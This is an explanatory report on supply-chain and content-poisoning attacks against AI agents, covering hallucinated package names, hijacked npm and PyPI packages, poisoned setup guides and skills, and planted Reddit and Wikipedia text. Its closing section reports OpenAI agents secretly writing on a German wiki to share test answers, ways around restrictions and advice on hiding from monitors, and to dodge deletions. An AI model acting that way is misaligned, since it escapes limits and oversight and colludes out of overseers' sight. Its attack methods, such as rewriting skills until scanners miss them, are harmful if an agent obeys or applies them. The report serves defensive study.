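Even an agent with internet access may not check a name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked coding assistants to download projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The request gave only the project's name, so the assistant had to work out which account owned it, and it often guessed wrong. The researchers had placed their own material at an address that models were likely to guess. Out of 20 attempts, each of the six assistants fetched it between 7 and 20 times. Guessing a GitHub address is much the same mistake as guessing a package name.

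Checking the index protects an agent only until an attacker registers the name. After that, the lookup succeeds, and a careless agent may take this as evidence that the package is genuine.

The agent then needs other clues, such as the age of the package and who published it. Hillah and colleagues built a filter that looks for these clues in PyPI's records. They tested it on code that models had written for prompts about obscure or invented software, and it flagged ten cases that a simple lookup had missed. All ten involved two recently registered packages with no named author. The researchers don't claim that either package is malicious, and the filter gave each only about a 30 per cent probability of being a problem.

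### Invented names in shared instructions

An invented package name can outlast the conversation that produced it if somebody copies it into a document. Durnas recounts an early test by Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security. In early 2024, Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. A tool of that kind exists, but programmers get it by installing the huggingface_hub package.

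Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the mistaken install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The test showed that an invented name could attract many downloads, but it did not show how many came from agents.

A later case involved agent skills, which are text files that explain to an agent how to do a particular kind of task, often with commands to run. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such command to a GitHub project. On 17 October 2025, the project's maintainer had added 47 skills written by a model, apparently without human review. At least two of them contained a command to run react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. The model had probably merged the names of two real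 tools for updating code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

The command used npx, a program that fetches a package from npm and runs it in one step. npx asks for confirmation before it fetches a new package, but an agent can give that confirmation itself.

The error spread as other programmers copied the project. About 100 copies kept the file in its original location, one user put it into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026 the command appeared in 237 GitHub projects, none of them well known. Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name that day with an empty package so no attacker could take it.

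The package had about 74 downloads on the first day. Eriksen attributes these to mirror sites and security scanners, which fetch new packages automatically. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads. Similar placeholder packages usually get none after the first day, so Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill.

This is plausible, but a download count doesn't identify the downloader, and a person who copied the command would also have raised the count. The total for the five days was also only 12.

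Lanyado and Eriksen both registered names before an attacker did. Durnas also mentions a possible real attack, a malicious npm package called unused-imports. The genuine package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and a model could easily drop the first part of the name. A person could make the same mistake, and Durnas acknowledges that nobody can prove what the attacker intended. The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. npm has put it under a security hold.

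### Missing packages in vendors' own documentation

Better evidence that agents install such packages comes from files that software vendors publish for agents. A website's llms.txt file is a short guide for language models, with links to important pages and often installation commands. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files.

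Some of the files refer to packages that nobody has registered. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defense contractors, large technology firms and Fortune 500 companies. The startup found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer companion files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, referred to at least one package or web domain that anyone could register.

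Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the startup as Pandex and reports 237 outdated or mistaken references. It puts the number of files at 8,565, so one of the two published totals is probably a misprint.

Unregistered names can appear even when a model hasn't made them up. Some references contained typos, while others named packages that had moved, disappeared or not yet been released. Some of the web domains had expired. An attacker can exploit any name that is free, whatever the cause.

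The Pandex researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. The first connection came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware, and within an hour there was one from a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups.

The packages also recorded which programs started each installation. The programs included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research. These records show that agents took part in the installations, which the download counts for react-codeshift couldn't establish. They don't show how many other agents read the same files and declined to install the package, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

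The researchers singled out Clerk, which sells login software, in a passage that a reader quotes below Schneier's article. Clerk's own instruction file contained a normal-looking install command for a package that nobody had registered. An agent that trusted only official documentation would still have run the command.

Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, contrasts this with prompt injection. In this attack, a real company writes a harmless instruction, which becomes dangerous only when someone else later claims the name. The file never changes, so a filter for planted commands would find nothing to flag. The researchers' own packages were harmless, but Tom's Hardware reports that they found one case of someone already using the method to distribute malware.

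## Malicious packages, add-ons and setup instructions

Attackers can also choose a package name themselves, without waiting for a model to invent one or a vendor to print a wrong one. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the index arrives as a new package, often under a name that imitates a known one. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a package called ethereim, one letter away from the blockchain Ethereum. During installation on a Windows computer, it decrypted a hidden program that fetched more code from the attacker's website. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and some malware stays up for years. *CHASE* also mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and was downloaded 37,100 times between March 2021 and its discovery in November 2024.

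An attacker with a stolen maintainer account can add malicious code to a package that people already use, instead of imitating one. The name is correct, the package has a long history, and many computers fetch the new version automatically. The code can also reach people who install other packages that depend on the compromised one. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier finding that anyone who installs an average npm package also trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

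Other attacks rely on text that the agent reads. An attacker could hide an instruction in a package's description, although the closest evidence comes from documentation. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Qu and colleagues in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against well-defended coding agents, but the same content succeeded in 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of cases when hidden in documentation that the agents reused. An attacker can also edit a project's setup instructions so that the agent downloads packages from an index the attacker runs.

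### Why a warning after installation is too late

A malicious package can run its code during installation, from a script on npm or a setup file on PyPI, or when a program loads it. An earlier study cited by Toda and Mori found that 87.6 per cent of malicious PyPI packages ran their malicious code when installed or loaded.

An agent usually installs a package and loads it within a single task, to check that it works. If the agent becomes suspicious after that, the package's code may already have copied the user's passwords and access keys, and removing the package won't undo that.

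Attackers prefer installation scripts because they don't have to wait for anyone to use the package, according to GitHub, which runs npm. *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, GitHub's July 2026 announcement of npm version 12, says that npm no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts unless the user has allowed them, and by default no longer fetches dependencies from other web addresses. This removes the fastest route for attacking people who upgrade, but malicious code can still run when a program loads the package. Users allow scripts with another npm command (GitHub, 2026), so an agent that can run commands could presumably allow them itself.

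### Stolen accounts in 2025 and 2026

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of software-building tools installed about 6 million times a week. *S1ngularity*, by Strumpflohner, traces the attack to a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflows. The attackers only had to propose a change with commands in its title to start a chain of events that ended with the theft of the project's npm token, a credential that lets a program publish packages.

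The malware searched each victim's computer for sensitive data and posted what it found on GitHub. It also tried to use AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini. Kurmi (2025) calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for and steal data. The malicious versions were available for four hours according to Strumpflohner, or just over five according to Kurmi. The attack didn't require an agent to choose the package, since the malware looked for agents once it was on the computer.

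The first Shai-Hulud worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself, followed in September. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how it worked. The malware searched a developer's computer for credentials, logged in to npm as that developer, inserted itself into the developer's other packages and published them. Anyone who installed one of those packages could then spread the worm further.

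KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the first package appears to have changed at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September. GitHub learned of the attack the same day. Later that month, in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub reported removing more than 500 packages and blocking uploads containing known traces of the worm.

The worm's link to AI is slight. Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks concluded the attacker had used a language model to write the malicious script. This doesn't show whether coding agents installed the packages, although an agent that installed them would have run the worm just as a person would. Microsoft reports that a later variant also writes itself into the project settings of Claude and a popular code editor.

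The TeamPCP campaign of March 2026 reached a coding agent. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers compromised on 19 March, through a worm on npm to two PyPI packages. The first, LiteLLM, lets programs use models from many AI companies and has 15 to 20 million installations a week. Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March, and two of the other package, Telnyx, appeared on 27 March.

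FutureSearch, an AI research company, was the first to report the malicious LiteLLM release to PyPI. Its report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), says an MCP add-on running inside the coding tool Cursor had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency. The release contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even if no program loaded LiteLLM. The file collected access keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers. A bug also made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed, which led to its discovery. An engineer then used Claude Code to help find the cause.

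Checking package names would not have prevented this infection. The LiteLLM package had the correct name and came from the correct index, and it was installed as a dependency of something else.

PyPI received the first report about LiteLLM 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. It quarantined Telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, while Daniel Hnyk found 46,996 in 46 minutes, as reported in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). That is roughly 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so most of the difference comes from the length of the period each figure covers. One automated system can download the same package many times, so neither figure is a count of victims, and neither shows how many downloads came from agents.

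A month earlier, an attacker had hijacked the npm package of Cline, a coding agent. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that the attacker used a stolen token on 17 February to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, another agent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but Cline's users hadn't asked for it. The package had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

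An AI agent seems to have given the attacker the token. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports that the attacker put an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, and that an AI bot sorting the issues followed it. If so, a hidden instruction to one agent led to malicious changes in another agent's package.

### An experiment with setup instructions

In July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf published an experiment on how agents respond to attacks in a project's own instructions. They built realistic Python projects with working code and put one attack into each, usually in the setup guide or the list of required packages. Without mentioning security, they then asked agents to read the project files, install everything and load the main module to check that it worked.

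The experiment covered nine combinations of seven models and four coding programs. Most of the twelve scenarios ran ten times per combination. An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the attack before installing anything, so a later warning counted as a failure.

Agents caught obvious misspellings of package names, such as "tranformers", in 268 of 270 runs. They had more trouble with plausible misspellings, such as "azurecore" for the real package azure-core, and caught those in 217 of 270 runs. Cursor accounted for 28 of those 53 failures.

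Wrong sources were much harder to detect. A setup guide can make the installer search a second index as well as PyPI, which companies routinely do for their private packages. In the experiment, the second index belonged to the attacker and was on the user's own machine in one version and on the public web in another. A third version hid the reference to the index in the list of required packages, which the installer reads automatically.

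| Program and model | Plausible misspelling caught (of 30) | Local index caught (of 10) | Web index caught (of 10) | Hidden index caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
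| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 in Claude Code downloaded the package without installing it and found code that searched for passwords and keys, so it refused to continue. In a run that failed, Sonnet 4.6 never looked inside the package and told the user that the setup was complete.

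Another scenario used dependency confusion. The project needed a package from the second index, but that index also offered a fake copy of a common testing tool with a very high version number. The installation program picks the highest version, so it took the fake. Claude Code and Copilot CLI caught this in every run, whichever model they used, while Codex CLI and Cursor caught it in only 5 of 40 runs.

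Across all the tests of misspelled names, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 of 1,080 runs, and in 68 of those they flagged it afterwards. Bagmar and Saraf also listed old package versions with published security flaws, and agents installed these in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 warned about the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations of model and tool never mentioned it. A late warning about a security flaw is still useful because the flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, whereas a malicious package may already have done damage by the time the agent flags it.

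Whether a model caught the attack depended heavily on the program running it. Given the same project with the local index, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 with the web index never caught it in Claude Code but did in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before running commands and the second to Copilot CLI's security instructions. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because the programs differ in several ways at once.

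The models were often able to recognize the danger. When asked for a quick security review after installing a malicious package, Sonnet 4.6 identified the problem in all ten runs. Instructions given in advance also helped, but only with the danger they named. As the researchers told the Codex models more specifically to check sources, detection of the hidden index rose from 0 to 93 per cent, while the same instructions had no effect on packages with known flaws.

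Every agent resisted one attack, in which an error message included an instruction to install an extra package. The agents suspected the message because the project's own files didn't list the package. They were much less careful when the malicious instruction was in those files.

Most of the source attacks used only one example each, so other packages or web addresses might give different rates. The researchers also didn't test people, who may follow a setup guide without checking where it sends them. They estimate that more than 5,500 setup guides on GitHub refer to a second index. Many of these are presumably legitimate, so an agent that refused all of them would often be wrong.

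The problem extends beyond Python. Bagmar and Saraf repeated the index attack on npm and on Cargo, the package tool for the Rust language, with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The only refusals before installation came from Opus 4.8, when the npm index was on the public web.

### Skills that steer the choice of package

A skill can affect every task for which the agent loads it, whereas a setup guide affects only one project. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied skills that make an agent prefer an attacker's package, an attack they call Dependency Steering. The user asks for ordinary code, and the agent adds the package because the skill's instructions recommend it. Unlike in slopsquatting, the attacker chooses the package's name in advance.

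The researchers used one model to write a short passage in the style of a company security policy and added the passage to an ordinary skill. A second model wrote code with that skill loaded, and an automated judge scored how fully the code used the attacker's package. The system kept the approaches that worked and reused them in later attempts.

The researchers tested five models that anyone can download, from the small Phi-4-mini to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on tasks that would normally call for a popular package named requests. An attack succeeded if the attacker's package, awesome_request, appeared in the code or its installation instructions. On one set of tasks, a plain recommendation in the skill succeeded in 7 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the optimized text in 35 to 100 per cent. On questions from Stack Overflow, the optimized text succeeded in 21 to 72 per cent.

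Even when the package had the meaningless name "dhskhdjn", the optimized text succeeded in 26 to 100 per cent of cases.

Many security scanners missed the altered skills. Of three tools that examine a skill without running it, two found nothing and the third rated the risk as low. Of four tools that use AI to judge skills, only Snyk's detected the attack. SandyClaw, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors its behavior, flagged it as malicious. The researchers then used the scanners' feedback to rewrite a skill. Snyk's tool no longer reported a problem, SandyClaw lowered its verdict to "suspicious", and the skill still worked in 65.5 per cent of cases.

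The attack is less stealthy than these results suggest. For the main tests, the researchers turned off the part of their scoring that rewarded inconspicuous text and allowed the skill to name the package openly. The attack still worked when they disguised the name in simple ways, but its success rate fell to zero when they removed or heavily obscured the name. Reviewers could therefore check skills for unfamiliar package names.

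Liu and colleagues also examined only the generated code, not how often an agent would then install the package. The models they tested were much weaker than the leading commercial ones. The results show that a skill can control which package a small model chooses, but not how often this would happen in products such as Claude Code or Codex.

### Directories of skills and MCP servers

Public directories of skills work much like package indexes. Other directories list MCP servers, the add-ons that give an agent tools. Many of these servers run as programs on the user's computer, so a malicious one can do the same harm as a malicious package.

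The security company OX Security tested how easily an attacker could get a malicious entry into such directories. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that 9 out of 11 accepted a malicious test entry. In another summary, the company says that the nine accepted it without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves the result for one directory unexplained.

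The test measured insertion, the first of the five steps to harm. A success rate of 9 in 11 would put the probability of that step at about 0.8, although 11 directories are a small sample. The test didn't measure how long a malicious entry would survive, or how many people or agents would choose it over others.

Attackers have also used a skill directory. MCPProxy (2026), a software vendor's site, reports that 341 malicious skills with plausible names and professional packaging entered OpenClaw's official registry in January 2026. The figure doesn't show how many agents loaded them. OX Security advises users to install MCP servers only from official directories, but the malicious OpenClaw skills were in an official registry.

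## Encyclopedias and community pages

An attacker who edits an encyclopedia article depends on a reader believing it, because the text can't run on anyone's computer. The researcher Ron Stoner used 6 Nimmt!, a card game from 1994, to test how much work this takes. As far as Stoner knows, the game has no world championship. In early 2025 Stoner invented one, claimed to have won it in Munich, and got several chatbots to repeat the claim.

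### Two sources with one author

Stoner registered the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12, used a language model to generate a press release about the victory, and published it there. Stoner then added a paragraph about the championship to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only the press release. The whole job took about twenty minutes.

Anyone who checks the Wikipedia paragraph will follow the citation to a website that confirms it. A chatbot with web search may find both pages and treat their agreement as corroboration, even though the paragraph repeats the website and the same person wrote both. Wikipedia's reputation makes the website look more credible, and the website supplies the citation that readers expect from Wikipedia. Stoner calls this circular citation.

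Stoner then asked a few chatbots who the 6 Nimmt! world champion was, and reports that "multiple frontier LLMs" repeated the claim. Stoner includes screenshots of the answers but doesn't name the models in the text. The case shows that the attack can work, but Stoner doesn't report how often it failed.

The choice of subject made the attack easier. Stoner estimates that only about ten pages on the web have anything useful on the question, so one well-placed edit could dominate the search results. There was also no real champion whose name a model might have learned in training. Invented package names give an attacker the same advantage.

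The edit stood from early 2025 until 2026, when someone removed it within minutes of Stoner publishing the story.

It isn't clear how much the Wikipedia edit contributed, because Stoner didn't test the website alone. A website alone can be enough to spread a false claim through chatbots. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote a false article on a personal website about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini app, repeated it. The Wikipedia edit would matter more to an agent that consults Wikipedia directly or gives it extra weight.

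An attacker might also imitate Wikipedia instead of editing it. Ernicke's *Desinformation* describes leaked documents about a Russian troll factory that is said to be building a German-language clone of Wikipedia, in the hope that AI systems will treat it as a reputable source. Such a site would have no independent editors to remove false claims.

### The same few pages in many searches

Few people ask about 6 Nimmt! champions, so an attacker who wants money would prefer to target a popular question, such as which antivirus software to buy. Many pages compete to answer popular questions, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that this competition is weaker than it looks.

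Deep-research agents break a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. An attacker who wants to mislead such an agent doesn't have to predict each search if the same page keeps turning up. If that page is user-generated content, meaning that members of the public can write or edit it, the attacker can add text to it.

The researchers prepared 176 questions in 11 groups, each on one topic, such as cancelling an internet contract with Comcast, finding brunch in Detroit or choosing a dating app for divorced men over 50. Most questions within a group were rewordings of each other. The researchers picked topics on which people often consult community pages and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't apply to web searches in general.

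They put the questions to three systems with public code, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google search results and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini. User-generated content made up 16.7 per cent of the pages retrieved by Co-STORM, 18.7 per cent of those retrieved by STORM and 23.4 per cent of those retrieved by OmniThink. Reddit supplied more than half of this content in each system.

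For each page, the researchers calculated its recurrence, which is the share of a group's questions for which the agent retrieved that page:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the group

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a Dyson, so the video's recurrence was 1. A page with high recurrence reaches many users, although the agent may ignore its content.

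STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions in the same group, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. In STORM, 48 of these recurring pages came from questions about leaving Comcast and one came from questions about weight-loss supplements. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a comment on one of them could affect users of both systems.

An attacker can find these pages cheaply by running the same kind of system and recording what it retrieves. Triedman told Indicator, which covers digital investigations, that a run costs two cents.

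### What thirteen words can do

The researchers built software that intercepted search results on their way to the agent and added a short text to chosen pages, but only when the search engine had returned those pages on its own. They didn't post anything on the live web, to avoid misleading real people.

In the main test, the text was about 13 words long and went into the search snippet, the extract of about 25 words shown with each result. The three systems normally receive only snippets of Reddit threads because Reddit blocks simple programs from downloading its pages.

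For a question about Mexican food near Austin, for example, the researchers added 12 words to the snippet of a Reddit post to recommend Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report listed several real restaurants and then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended", with the Reddit page as its source.

The researchers counted an exposure when the agent received the altered text, and a mention when the invented name appeared in the final report. No report mentioned the name without exposure, so the overall rate is a simple product:

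Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

One version of the test altered only the user-generated page that the system retrieved most often for each topic. Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6 per cent of runs and mentioned the invented name in 50.6 per cent of those, so the name appeared in about 30.7 per cent of all reports.

These two factors correspond to exposure and, roughly, acceptance in the five steps from planting to harm. The experiment assumed insertion and survival, and it didn't include action because the agents only wrote reports.

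| System | Where the researchers added text | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | Snippet of one page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Snippets of three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Full text of three pages | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | Snippet of one page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Snippets of three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
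| STORM | Full text of three pages | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | Snippet of one page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Snippets of three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Full text of three pages | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

OmniThink resisted the poisoning best because it passes on only the three passages most similar to the subject of each report section, which often excluded the planted text. Co-STORM has no such filter and cited an altered page every time it received one.

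For each topic, the researchers also altered every result from one Reddit community or other forum. This raised STORM's overall rate to 51.4 per cent. OmniThink's overall rate was 20.0 per cent, although it received altered text in 86.4 per cent of runs.

After exposure to one altered page, the systems mentioned a made-up roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, but a made-up cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. These rates are rough because there were only 11 questions on roadside assistance and 22 on cryptocurrency.

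Very short texts were less effective. With an eight-word text, most reports on the Comcast questions cited the page, but only 15 to 43 per cent of exposed reports mentioned the invented service. With about 21 words, Co-STORM mentioned the service every time and STORM did so in 88.9 per cent of cases.

In the snippet test, the attacker's words always appeared in the snippet, which gave the attacker a large advantage. A search engine chooses which words of a page to show, and it might leave out a new comment near the bottom of a long thread. The test's exposure rates are therefore probably too high for a real comment on the same page.

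### Planted text in a full thread

In a second test, the researchers gave the systems complete Reddit threads from an archive instead of snippets. The threads were typically about 1,000 words long, and the researchers added about 130 words at the end. The planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of all the text retrieved, depending on the system.

The full-text test altered three pages, so it is fairer to compare its results with those for three altered snippets than with those for one. The rate of mentions after exposure was 9 to 12 percentage points lower in each system with full text than with three snippets. Exposure was also lower, and Co-STORM's overall rate dropped from 40.9 to 18.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compare the full-text results with those for one altered snippet and find little change for Co-STORM.

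The attack still worked in about one in five reports for two of the systems and almost one in three for STORM. The end of a thread is also a poor position for the attacker because some systems truncate long texts, so a popular comment near the top could work more often.

### Recommending a supplement that doesn't exist

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit said they were already facing this kind of manipulation. The researchers then ran another test with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them. They used Co-STORM with snippets and tried to get an invented compound into its reports. In one example, the planted text posed as a post by a user who had found the original compound disappointing and felt better after switching to the invented one.

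Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5 per cent) and mentioned the invented compound in 46 reports (10 per cent of the total). When it received the text, it mentioned the compound 46.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as in the main test. The attack succeeded less often overall because the questions were more varied, so fewer of them led to an altered page.

A mention isn't necessarily a recommendation. One report said only that some users had switched to the compound for better results. Even that could interest someone already considering an unapproved substance. The questions also came from Reddit, which presumably made Reddit threads more likely to appear in the search results.

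### Three defenses and their costs

Zhang and colleagues first tried blocking Co-STORM from retrieving anything from eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This prevents the attack through those sites but leaves the agent with less material. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to make up for the loss, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but they measured only a small effect. A model graded the reports 4.26 out of 5 on average with blocking, down from 4.30 without it. They argue that such grades mainly reflect writing quality and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, especially for questions about local restaurants, but the study doesn't demonstrate it. Blocking also misses any writable site that isn't on the list, and it would have done nothing about 6nimmt.com.

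The next approach was to filter what the agent reads. Some older attacks on retrieval systems used garbled strings of words, which a filter can recognize because a language model assigns them low probability. The researchers used three measures of predictability to compare 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones. The planted text was more predictable than what Reddit users had written, so a filter that removed improbable text would have removed genuine comments and kept the planted ones. Removing the more predictable text instead would help only a little, since the three measures scored between 0.615 and 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

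A language model could instead judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would increase model calls by 7 to 11 per cent if it covered only user-generated content, and by 33 to 61 per cent if it covered every page. They didn't measure how many planted texts it would catch, so it may work better than the defenses they tested.

The last approach was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. The researchers compared each successful attack's report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89 in similarity of meaning, while pairs of clean reports from the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. The clean pairs are an imperfect baseline because their reports answered differently worded questions. Still, a report with one extra recommendation looks much like any other, and in practice a defender wouldn't have a clean copy to compare it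 with.

None of these tests checked the claim itself, for example by looking for Sol Azteca in another source.

### From Reddit to Wikipedia and commercial agents

GPT-4o-mini is old and small by late-2026 standards. Stronger models were somewhat harder to mislead in the earlier experiments with false search results, so the rates for current deep-research products could be lower than those in the table.

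The researchers put the same 176 questions to Google's and OpenAI's deep-research agents and counted the citations, but they didn't attack any commercial product because this would have required publishing false recommendations on the live web. User-generated content made up 623 of the 5,157 citations in Gemini Deep Research (12.1 per cent). One video about cancelling Comcast's service appeared in 19 reports. In OpenAI Deep Research, such content made up 3 of 748 citations (0.4 per cent).

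An agent may read pages that it doesn't cite, so these counts are a lower limit. The large difference between the two products still suggests that an attack through Reddit would be far less likely to work on OpenAI's agent, at least in the version the researchers used. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Mochizuki and colleagues on ordinary AI search, in which 7 to 30 per cent of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to change.

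The evidence on encyclopedias is weaker. Most of the altered pages were Reddit threads, and the study counted Wikipedia in an "other" group with Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. These five sites together supplied only about 1.3 to 1.6 per cent of the pages that the systems retrieved. The questions were mostly about products and services, on which Wikipedia has little information.

It is therefore an inference that the attack would work through Wikipedia, though a reasonable one, because the systems treat text from any page in much the same way. The success rate could be quite different. An attacker on Wikipedia can rewrite the article itself instead of only adding a comment, as on Reddit. But other editors can rewrite it too, and an advertisement for a restaurant would stand out more in an encyclopedia than in a discussion of where to eat.

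A false statement about an obscure subject may last much longer. Zhang and colleagues recount that one editor of Chinese Wikipedia created hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022.

### The slower route through training data

An entry can also reach a model through its training data. Almost every large text collection that developers use for training includes Wikipedia, so a false statement there could influence a model that never looks up the article.

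In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described how false edits can outlast quick corrections. Developers often train on a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia from a particular date. The copying process runs on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach an article and edit the article just beforehand. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but the snapshot, like other downstream copies, can keep the false text.

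Stoner's edit didn't need such timing, because it stayed up long enough for any snapshot taken in that period to include it. Stoner expects every leading model trained after the edit to have absorbed the fake championship. The experiment doesn't show this, because it relied on chatbots that search the web. Testing whether a model had absorbed the claim in training would require turning its search tool off. Two short texts among billions may have no detectable effect on a model.

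Stoner cites a later finding by Anthropic that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise models of very different sizes. That work concerned backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers, so it doesn't establish how many edits would cause a model to learn a false claim.

Reports sometimes confuse the two routes. Schneier presents the hot-dog article as a case of poisoned training data, but chatbots repeated its claims in less than a day. Developers take much longer to train and release a model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article through search. Once a false statement disappears from the page and from search results, an agent that searches will stop finding it, but a model trained on the statement may retain it until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

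### Wiki edits by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents began adding unwanted entries to wikis themselves. The best-documented case involved DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit. TechSpot notes that it has no connection with German Wikipedia. It was nearly abandoned, with only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

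OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to write on the public internet. They first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). Activity rose sharply in June. Researchers later identified more than 15,000 edits by agents. ICTbusiness reports nearly 17,000, about 98.5 per cent of them from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses.

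Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents used the wiki as a message board. While working on tests that OpenAI had set them, they exchanged answers, ways around restrictions and advice on hiding from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher.

The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. One agent noticed that they were working in alphabetical order and left the other agents directions to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The deletions show that the moderators had seen at least some of the activity, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed it until late August. Its scale and probable origin came to light in August through the researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd,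 who were looking for unauthorized AI behavior.

OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Besides DseWiki, Fortune (2026) describes close to 30 agent edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents left links to help each other with tasks.

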